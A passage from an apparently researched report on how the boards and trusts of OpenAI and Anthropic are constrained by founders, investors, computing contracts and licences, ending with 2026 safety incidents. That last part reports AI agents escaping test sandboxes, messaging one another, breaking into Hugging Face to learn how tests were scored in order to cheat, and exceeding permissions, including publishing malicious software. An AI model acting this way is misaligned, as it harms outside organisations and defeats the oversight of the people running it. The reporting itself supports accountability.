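A better objection is that outside shareholders sometimes want management to be more careful. The Straits Times reports that activist shareholders at Meta spent years trying to raise children's safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. Anthropic's founders have protected themselves against investors who want faster releases, but also against investors who might notice a danger the founders had missed. If the founders are careless, only the trust could stop them.

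### Who can take the trust's power away

Under the 2023 design, most changes to the trust needed the trustees' agreement, but what Anthropic called "failsafe" provisions let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without it. In their 2023 accounts, Anthropic and its lawyers said the threshold would rise as the trust gained power, but did not give the percentages.

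Anthropic defended the failsafe, a clause that lets investors change the trust, by arguing that such a new arrangement was unlikely to be right on the first attempt. That is reasonable, because trustees who elect their own successors could otherwise keep a bad policy in place indefinitely. But the clause is a concern for anyone relying on the trust to resist investors. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that favoured Anthropic's model over OpenAI's and called attention to the investors' "kill switch".

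Before the listing, Amazon and Google looked like possible members of such a supermajority because they owned large stakes. The listing makes that less likely. If the threshold counts ordinary votes, all outside Class A holders together have about 38.7%, so they would need the founders' votes to reach it.

The founders are now a more obvious threat to the trust's power than the investors. If thezvi is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, the employees would do so through their Class E votes. He says they receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. On his reading, the power to overrule the trust belongs mostly to the people who run Anthropic and its other employees.

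If so, the trust is weakest against the people it would most need to overrule. If all seven founders opposed a decision to dismiss Dario Amodei, they would need to win over only their own staff, and OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that staff are likely to support a popular chief executive. But such a vote would be public and slow, and Anthropic would have to explain to customers and governments why it was removing its best-known safeguard. That might deter the founders even if they had the votes.

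Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share to disappear or pass to someone not bound by the trust's mission. KSL quotes Anthropic's aim of preserving "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but these provisions mostly permit directors to consider the public and would be a weak replacement for the trust.

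### Has the trust made a difference?

The trust is not publicly known to have opposed Anthropic's management on anything. It may have agreed with management, persuaded management in private or been too weak to try, and outsiders cannot tell which. Trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, Kahn reported, but neither side publishes the advice.

Anthropic never promised that the trust would voice public opposition. In 2023 it called the trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others, and said the trust was not meant to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. In the draft filing, Anthropic cited two examples of restraint: restricting access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, and choosing not to build image and video generators. These are the company's own descriptions. They suggest that management is sometimes willing to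 give up revenue, but not that the trust was involved in those decisions.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that he told them it could not. At the time the trust did not elect a majority of the board, so it could not have forced a dismissal. It now elects a majority, so it could. If Israel's assurance still holds, it is because Anthropic's directors must also consider shareholders' finances, or because the trustees would never use their power that way. Anthropic cannot assure investors that the trust will never surprise them while telling the public that it is a serious check.

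### How particular disputes would end

If the trust's four directors dismissed Dario Amodei for refusing to delay a release, the founders could not reverse the decision in an ordinary shareholder vote, because they do not elect those directors.

Even if Amodei were dismissed, he would probably stay on the board. OpenAI's directors could remove Altman from the board as well as from his job, but at Anthropic the founders and the public elect the director in Amodei's seat, and four founders could keep him there. Unless the dismissal was for cause, he might also keep his vote in Founder LLC. His successor would have to run a company where the other six founders hold important jobs and Amodei still attends board meetings. Finding someone willing to do this would be harder than winning the vote to dismiss him, and it isn't publicly known whether the trustees have a candidate.

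The trust's four directors can refuse to approve a merger of Anthropic that the founders want, and the founders can vote down one that those directors have approved. Investors cannot force a sale on either of them. An activist fund that bought Anthropic shares to demand higher profits would fail for the same reasons.

A dispute over the failsafe would be the hardest to settle. The trustees might claim that the founders were using it to escape supervision, and the founders might reply that the trust had strayed from its purpose. A Delaware court would have to interpret the documents with few or no precedents to guide it, while Anthropic continued to train and release models.

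The balance changes when the founders leave. Lichtenberg reported that the Class F share ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The draft that Reuters saw also counted the founders' successors, which could delay the change for a long time. The employees' Class E shares end with the Class F share. The board would then split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only some of the directors in any year. They would elect at most three of the seven, while the trust would keep its four seats and its trustees would still choose their own successors.

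## How do investors' money and rights to the technology constrain a board?

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust each choose most or all of their company's directors, but those directors depend on money and computers from investors, suppliers and customers. Their contracts with the company stay in force even if the board changes. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI also gives it a right to use OpenAI's models.

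Contract terms, payment dates and sworn testimony document some of the pressure that investors' money and technology rights put on a board. The rest is inferred from who would lose money if the board stopped work, but an investor with a strong motive to pressure directors may never have done so.

### Money with a condition attached

Investors who buy ordinary shares cannot ask for their money back because they are unhappy with the directors. OpenAI's investors negotiated stronger terms that made their funding conditional on a decision only the board could make.

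The $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in October 2024 would have become debt if the company had not restructured within two years. OpenAI would then have had to repay the money with interest, and if it failed, the investors would have had a claim on its assets ahead of its owners. The sum was more than six times the revenue OpenAI had expected for 2023.

In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. If the board had refused to restructure, it would have risked losing money that OpenAI had not yet received but had probably planned to spend.

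OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, about nine weeks before SoftBank's deadline. The investors' conditions are documented, but nobody has shown that they changed a director's vote. OpenAI's executives already wanted to restructure because they needed investors. The for-profit arm of 2019 existed because Microsoft and other backers wanted a return and would not donate billions of dollars, as Fortune (2025) explained. The conditions probably affected the date of the restructuring more than the decision to do it. In May 2025, OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control, and SoftBank kept investing, so its condition apparently did not require the nonprofit to give up control.

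Microsoft's earlier terms also made delay expensive. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on an investment of about $13 billion. According to California Insider, the target would rise by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation, until OpenAI met it. Four such increases would have taken it to about $191 billion before inflation. The nonprofit stood to receive what was left once investors had reached their caps, so a board that slowed sales for safety would have delayed the nonprofit's share. There is no public evidence that the directors considered this. The restructuring replaced the capped returns with ordinary stock.

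Offering money gives an outsider little power over a board that doesn't need it. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that a group led by Elon Musk's xAI made a formal takeover offer in February 2025, according to CNA's *Key moments in the Musk vs OpenAI trial*. OpenAI's directors rejected the offer, and the bidders had no vote or contract they could use to pressure the board.

### Anthropic's computing bill

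Contracts for future computing capacity can constrain a board even when no investor makes a demand. Anthropic's came to about $895.4 billion when it went public.

Some of Anthropic's computing commitments are not fixed. An earlier draft of its IPO filing listed at least $518 billion in commitments over a decade, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of these commitments or had to pay for them whether or not it used the capacity. The final cost of some agreements depends on how much capacity the supplier delivers, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that Anthropic can leave its contract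 with SpaceX on 90 days' notice from 2027. SpaceX can leave on the same notice, according to InterCapital, an investment firm. Musk could therefore withdraw a large block of computing from a competitor within three months.

Anthropic owes $69.8 billion of its total commitments within twelve months, and had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September. If its directors stopped all work and the company earned nothing, that money would cover the commitments at that rate for about 23 months.

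The Tech Portal reported that the listing then raised $81.3 billion and that a private sale of shares to six technology companies raised another $26 billion. That brings the total to $239.1 billion before fees, enough to last about 41 months.

Both figures leave out salaries and other running costs, and both assume that every customer disappears overnight. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* gives enough detail for a rough correction. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, so its other costs were about $8 billion, or $16 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, so half that rate would bring in about $34 billion a year.

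| Assumption | Yearly shortfall | Cash at 30 September lasts | Cash with new capital lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments only, no revenue | $69.8 billion | 23 months | 41 months |
| Commitments and other costs, no revenue | $85.9 billion | 18 months | 33 months |
| Commitments and other costs, half of third-quarter revenue | $51.9 billion | 30 months | 55 months |

The estimates probably understate the bills in later years, because $825.6 billion of commitments remains after the first twelve months. Spread evenly over the following nine years, that would raise the bill to about $92 billion a year, and the 41 months in the first row would fall to about 34. The bill could be lower, though, because some contracts run to 2045 and a company in trouble would renegotiate.

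Even so, the bills alone would not force Anthropic to release a model that its directors wanted to hold back for a few months or even a year. Losing customers is the bigger danger. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers supplied roughly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can cut their spending at any time. If a competitor released a better model during the delay, some of them could leave within weeks, and the directors would have to guess how many before deciding.

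The contracts also require Anthropic to pay for most of its computing whether it uses the machines or not, so directors who halted a training run would save very little. They could recover some of the cost by using the idle machines to serve customers of older models, if there were enough demand.

### Why more capital cuts both ways

The listing and private sale added about 18 months to the simplest estimate. They also mean far more people would lose money from a pause.

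Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83. A 10% fall would cost its shareholders about $110 billion, slightly more than the company had just raised. A private company's value changes mainly when it sells shares, so its directors can deal with bad news between sales. Anthropic's directors and every employee with shares will see the market's reaction to a delay within minutes. A fall in the share price doesn't reduce the company's cash, but it makes it more expensive to raise money or pay staff in stock.

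A company that raises money also tends to take on new commitments. thezvi counts roughly $800 billion of compute commitments in Anthropic's October filing and expects the company to need more. If Anthropic spends the proceeds on longer and larger contracts, its cash will last fewer months. The directors can prevent this by keeping a reserve, and so far they seem to have kept one. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company still held in cash 80% of the $141.1 billion it had raised.

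The buyers in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all make chips or sell computing services. As shareholders and suppliers, they have reason to want Anthropic to keep expanding. This is an inference from their interests, and none of them is publicly known to have objected to a delay.

Anthropic's account of its strategy is firmer evidence of pressure. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the core of the business plan is using AI to build better AI faster, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to competitors if it failed to do this. He also reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. Directors who later slowed the work would have to explain to shareholders why they departed from that plan.

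The documents also contain some evidence that commitments worth hundreds of billions of dollars did not make it impossible for Anthropic to delay its work. According to The Indian Express, the company disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. This is the company's own account, and delaying training is easier than withdrawing a product that customers already use.

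Employees' shares have a separate timetable. Most of Anthropic's existing holders must now wait up to 180 days, until about 18 May 2027, before selling freely. The co-founders and holders of more than 0.5% must wait up to 365 days.

Employees could sell a tenth of their holdings on the first day, but the value of the rest still depends on the price next spring. If the board delayed a major model in April, staff would be unable to sell before the price fell. They would have less reason to object to a delay in June, when those who feared a long pause could sell. No employee is known to have pressed Anthropic's board for this reason. The closest documented case is OpenAI in 2023, when Sam Altman's dismissal put a tender offer in doubt.

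### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Redmond Channel Partner (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI gave it rights to intellectual property but not control of the company. That is legally right, but a board that controls a company does not necessarily control every use of its models. Although OpenAI's directors can order their staff to stop work, they cannot order Microsoft to stop using what it has already licensed.

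Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports that, according to Nadella, Microsoft at first sold OpenAI computing at a discount and hoped for a marketing benefit. Microsoft then invested in 2019, 2021 and 2023, and each deal combined money with technology. It supplied $13 billion, cloud computing and custom-built supercomputers.

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion, OpenAI announced that it would "license some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs rather than build a product, which would have meant changing its focus. The licence excluded AGI. The 36-page contract stayed private until the Musk trial. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

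OpenAI's nonprofit directors decided when the company had achieved artificial general intelligence, and that decision would end Microsoft's commercial rights to the new technology. This power gave the directors a strong bargaining position, at least on paper, because Microsoft had billions at stake and could one day lose those rights.

But the clause was poorly suited to ordinary safety concerns. A model could be dangerously good at breaking into computer networks without outperforming people at most valuable work. Directors who stopped such a model could not have honestly invoked the clause, and Microsoft would have kept its rights to the earlier technology.

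In 2023, the definition of AGI became a financial one. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information that the agreement that year counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. OpenAI's directors could then exclude Microsoft only once OpenAI could earn enough to pay those investors off. This protected Microsoft well, but the definition had no obvious connection to how capable or dangerous a system was.

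If the board had stopped work under these terms, Microsoft could probably have kept selling the models it already had, but it would have received nothing new from OpenAI. It had the computers to run those models. Its offer to hire OpenAI's staff in November 2023 was credible partly because it already held these rights.

The October 2025 restructuring gave Microsoft ordinary stock and a longer licence. Under the terms listed in Microsoft (2025), OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and now covered models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods behind the models, would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

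Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it had to stay within computing limits, which were far above the computing power of any system used to train leading models at the time. In return, OpenAI could develop some products with other companies, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, nearly twice the value of Microsoft's stake.

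Under these terms, Microsoft could have kept selling OpenAI's models for years after a halt and used them in its own attempt to build AGI. The rights that Microsoft kept to 2032 included the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. Microsoft also had some rights to models that OpenAI intended only for internal use, because those counted as research.

Neither company's public account of the contract settles whether Microsoft's licence would have covered a finished model if OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had halted its release, though the full contract may. Microsoft might have argued that the licence covered the model, and OpenAI that the model was now for internal use only. OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission on safety questions, but that rule does not bind Microsoft's directors, who answer to ordinary shareholders.

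In February 2026 OpenAI took on new investors, and Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that Microsoft's exclusive licence and the AGI terms had not changed. By April the two companies had replaced both. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* traces the renegotiation to OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly settled the terms in person. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that Microsoft had been considering legal action over OpenAI's $50 billion arrangement with Amazon.

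The dispute over which cloud company could sell OpenAI's products is one of the better documented cases of investor pressure, though reports of a legal threat rely on unnamed sources. It shows that contract rights could hold up a deal that company law allowed OpenAI's directors to approve, although the dispute had nothing to do with safety.

Microsoft (2026) announced the new terms on 27 April. Its licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider, although its products normally launch first on Microsoft's. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes those words to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Irish Times confirms that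 the companies scrapped it. OpenAI's payments come to 20% of its sales, including sales through Amazon and Google. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper that the company gave up exclusivity in return for certainty.

OpenAI's directors can no longer end Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI, a power they never used, even if a panel of experts agreed with them. But OpenAI told The Irish Times that it was winding down the transfer of its newest research, except for what Microsoft needs to sell products. If the directors halted an early project today, Microsoft would probably have less material from which to continue it than under the October terms, which gives the directors somewhat more control over unfinished work.

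| Terms | What Microsoft could do if OpenAI's board stopped work | Could the directors end Microsoft's rights? |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Probably keep using the technology it had already licensed | Yes, for AGI, if they declared that OpenAI had built it |
| 2023 | Probably keep selling existing models on its own cloud | Only once OpenAI's systems could earn about $100 billion in profit |
| October 2025 | Use models and products through 2032 and research until 2030 at the latest; pursue AGI itself | Only the research rights early, and only if an expert panel verified AGI |
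| April 2026 | Use models and products through 2032; collect its share of any remaining sales through 2030 | No |

In July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had revised their partnership "again". The article is probably a late report of the deal they announced in April, because it describes the same change, the end of exclusivity.

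Microsoft has given up some control over OpenAI's business, but it still owns about a quarter of the company and collects a fifth of its revenue, so a long halt in sales would reduce both its income and the value of its stake. OpenAI has put off its stock listing to 2027, so it still depends on private investors, who will look closely at how much revenue Microsoft takes before investing.

### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

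Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic on terms that give them no vote in its board elections. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites Amazon's latest quarterly report on the $8 billion of convertible notes (loans that an investor can exchange for shares) that Amazon bought between 2023 and 2025. The notes were converting into nonvoting preferred stock. The Class N shares that Amazon and Google now hold also have no ordinary votes.

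Investors such as Amazon gain influence by supplying computers. According to InterCapital, Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to another $25 billion in Anthropic, with $5 billion paid immediately and the rest tied to milestones. In return, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Amazon would therefore receive several times what it invests, but as payment for a service that is expensive to provide.

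InterCapital does not specify the milestones. If they depend on Anthropic's sales or growth, a long pause ordered by the board could cost the company part of the $20 billion. According to capefearadvisors, a separate credit facility opens as Amazon meets its own targets for delivering computing, so a pause at Anthropic should not directly affect it. The facility expires 30 months after the listing. Losing $20 billion would have been serious before the listing, but that sum is now about 8% of the cash that Anthropic can draw on.

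Suppliers can also constrain Anthropic more directly. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* reports Anthropic's disclosure that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see it as a competitor and have been unwilling to provide all the computing capacity it needs. Companies list many possible risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, but this one had already happened. A supplier that rations computing limits how fast Anthropic can train and sell models, whatever its board decides.

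Amazon and Google could use their control over computing capacity mainly to slow Anthropic's growth, and would find it much harder to force a release. If they disliked a delay, they could refuse new capacity, but a company that has paused needs less capacity. They would also lose money on their shares and on reselling Claude during a pause. Anthropic would still owe them for computers under contracts it cannot cancel, and as long as it could pay, that income would offset part of their losses.

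Neither company is publicly known to hold a licence like Microsoft's. They resell Claude, so if Anthropic's board withdrew a model, they would presumably have to stop offering it, subject to any notice their contracts require. In this respect, Anthropic's directors have more control over their company's models than OpenAI's directors have over theirs.

### Know-how that leaves with staff

Researchers who leave a company take knowledge that investors cannot license and the board cannot keep. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A company can protect trade secrets, which are valuable information that it takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. The law covers source code, data and documents but not a person's general skill, and it is hard to distinguish a secret method from an experienced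 engineer's judgment.

In September 2025, Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in federal court in California, alleging that OpenAI had hired away its staff to obtain secrets, including the source code of its Grok models. OpenAI denied it. In February 2026 the judge rejected the complaint because it mostly described what departing employees had done and included little about OpenAI's own conduct, but she let xAI try again. The court dismissed the case in June.

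The ruling leaves open the possibility that someone took something. A company that hires someone who copied files is not automatically liable for the copying. To win, the former employer generally has to show that the new employer acquired, used or disclosed the secret and knew, or should have known, that it had been obtained improperly. That is hard to prove from outside, since most of the evidence is on the new employer's computers.

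A board that wants to stop a dangerous line of research can close the project, keep the code, remind departing staff of their confidentiality agreements and sue anyone who leaves with the files. But researchers who think the board is wrong can usually take up the same problem at a competitor, where they may need months to rebuild what they left behind. Those months may be useful if the company spends them warning others or developing safeguards.

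Dario Amodei's group left OpenAI and built a competitor, and OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft. xAI itself benefited from researchers' freedom to leave, since it started in 2023 with people who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The effect of this threat on particular board decisions is mostly inferred. It is harder to find a board that changed a safety decision because it feared losing researchers, partly because directors have little reason to admit it.

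## What did company leaders do when their models caused incidents in 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Each company paused some of its training and testing for a few weeks and tightened its safeguards before resuming. Executives announced these decisions. Directors may have approved some of them, but the companies' main accounts do not mention the two boards, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's trust.

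### What OpenAI missed before the break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents, which take many steps without a person directing each one, in an environment it had tried to cut off from the internet. The agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. They found a way out, shared what they learned with one another, and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research network. An internal model that OpenAI did not plan to release accounted for most of this activity.

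Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat.

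OpenAI had chances to catch this earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent leaving messages for other agents, and agents using internet access they should not have had. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage in a shared system. The managers who handled it did not know what the first team had seen. Their staff repaired the system, and OpenAI restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate, and on 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI gives this sequence in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and admits that some early signs should have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

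Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and found that they already had been. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

In 2023, some of OpenAI's directors feared that Altman would not tell them about a problem in time. In 2026, the information stopped at a much lower level of the company. If OpenAI's account is right, a chief executive who told his directors everything he knew in June would still not have told them about this problem. The committee's power to halt work is of little use against a danger that managers have not recognised.

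OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The system was not running during these tests. The claim is somewhat generous to the company, because OpenAI improved the monitors after the attack using what it had learned about this kind of behaviour.

METR's investigation provides good evidence about the agents but almost none about OpenAI's management. Its three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's internal investigation and planned remedies were also out of scope, so claims about who at the company knew what in May and June rest on its word. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.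 OpenAI could redact confidential material, and METR wrote that the company had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. METR also admitted that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in had affected some judgement calls in the drafting.

### The August pauses and Astra's release

OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, more than five weeks after it had traced the attack to its own agents.

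OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not say how large they were. The only concrete figure it gave was for the new monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing as the models being monitored. The company also moved engineers from other work, which Greg Brockman described at a conference in November. Accounts of his remarks differ. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reported that OpenAI redirected 25% of its production engineers to security, while Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported that it paused 25% of its production engineering projects.

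OpenAI also had concerns about a new model, GPT-6 Astra, which had taken no part in the attack. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top cyber risk level in its Preparedness Framework for safety. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI slowed Astra's development until it had better safeguards. A White House official told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026) that the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

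On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and, in the same post, judged its safeguards good enough for release. AFP reported that the rollout began two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company considered the safeguards sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations that tempted a model to attack surrounding systems instead of doing its task, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. At first, only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

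These are large improvements, but OpenAI wrote the tests, ran them and decided what counted as a pass. About one in twelve trick requests still got past the model's own refusals, and the company relied on additional safeguards to catch them.

Throughout its posts, OpenAI writes that "we" decided. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the company's leaders decide on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board's safety committee can review the decision. So the executives probably decided to release Astra, and the committee, which can halt a release, either agreed or did not intervene. Zico Kolter testified that the committee had twice asked for a delay, but he did so in the spring, so he cannot have been referring to Astra. It is slightly odd that OpenAI did not mention the committee, because telling the public that independent directors had approved its first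 Critical model would have helped its case.

### A second pause, a shelved model and no listing

The new safeguards did not prevent further incidents for long. In September, within about a month of restarting its largest run, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. An agent on a training task had used a gap in the internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. Agents had also gained unauthorised access to government websites. These details come from Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish report on a blog post by Altman and Brockman. They claimed that the pause had put OpenAI at a serious competitive disadvantage. When Webtekno published its report, it was unclear whether the pause had ended.

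At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

Altman also ruled out a stock listing in 2026, calling an offering "inappropriate" in the current circumstances, according to StartupCafe, a Romanian outlet that relayed CNBC's report. Only directors can authorise a company to issue shares, but it was the chief executive who announced this decision. OpenAI may have given up only the chance of an early listing, since its finance chief had told staff a month earlier to expect one in 2027 or sooner.

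OpenAI also had commercial reasons to delay going public. A prospectus would have had to describe the attack, the second round of incidents and the investigations that followed. California was already investigating the company, and in October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Altman still intends to list OpenAI eventually.

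### The Preparedness team and the argument among OpenAI's leaders

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and described the change as streamlining before a stock listing. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

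Both sides accept that different senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for each kind of risk. They disagree about whether those people still form a team, which matters because someone has to combine the separate assessments and argue for a delay.

*OpenAI Report Card* places the reorganisation just before the attack on Hugging Face, which would make it a possible cause. The Financial Times places it several weeks afterwards. If the newspaper is right, the reorganisation cannot explain the attack, but it would have come about a week before OpenAI had to assess Astra, the most dangerous model it had ever rated. OpenAI still recognised the danger under the new arrangement, but it is harder to know whether it could also resist pressure for an early release. Neither account mentions the directors, although OpenAI's agreement with California requires it to give the Foundation enough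 resources to oversee safety.

In November The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reported a dispute within the leadership. It also described an August call in which Brockman told the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, that her time at the company was ending after eight months. In public, Brockman and Altman have seemed united. At a joint appearance on 18 November, both opposed gradually handing control over to AI systems. This does little to refute the report, because they could agree on that and still disagree about how long a pause should last. It is unclear whether the dispute affected any of the decisions about Astra or the pauses.

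Staff also pushed for caution. After OpenAI dismissed them from its safety staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that 394 employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. OpenAI's employees had used their signatures to bring back a chief executive in November 2023, but the 394 were a smaller share of a much larger workforce and are not known to have threatened to leave.

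### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, five months before it disclosed incidents of its own. The original policy, from September 2023, committed the company to stop training more powerful models if their abilities exceeded its capacity to keep them safe. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a set of public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, took over part of the old policy's role.

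A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may overtake it, leaving the world no safer. Anthropic now wants a verifiable arrangement under which companies slow down together. But a promise to pause is most useful when a company has the most to lose by pausing, which is when competitors are close behind, and the new policy makes an exception for that situation. Several companies now release leading models within weeks of one another, so a significant lead is rare and the old promise would seldom apply.

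The 2024 version of the policy required the board to approve any changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the directors presumably approved the new version. The trust did not elect a majority of the board until April, so in February it could have objected to the change, but the directors it had chosen were too few to block it.

### Anthropic's breaches and its own pauses

Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat. A week later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents. The outside firm that built the tests had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet, while the instructions told the models they had no internet access. In the worst case, Claude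 Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

The earliest of the three incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months. Casar complained that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. The complaint seems fair. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million records and reported no others of similar severity. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

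In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on the model's own statements. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but anyone who relied on the first explanation, including its directors and trustees, would have thought that the problem was mostly a contractor's mistake.

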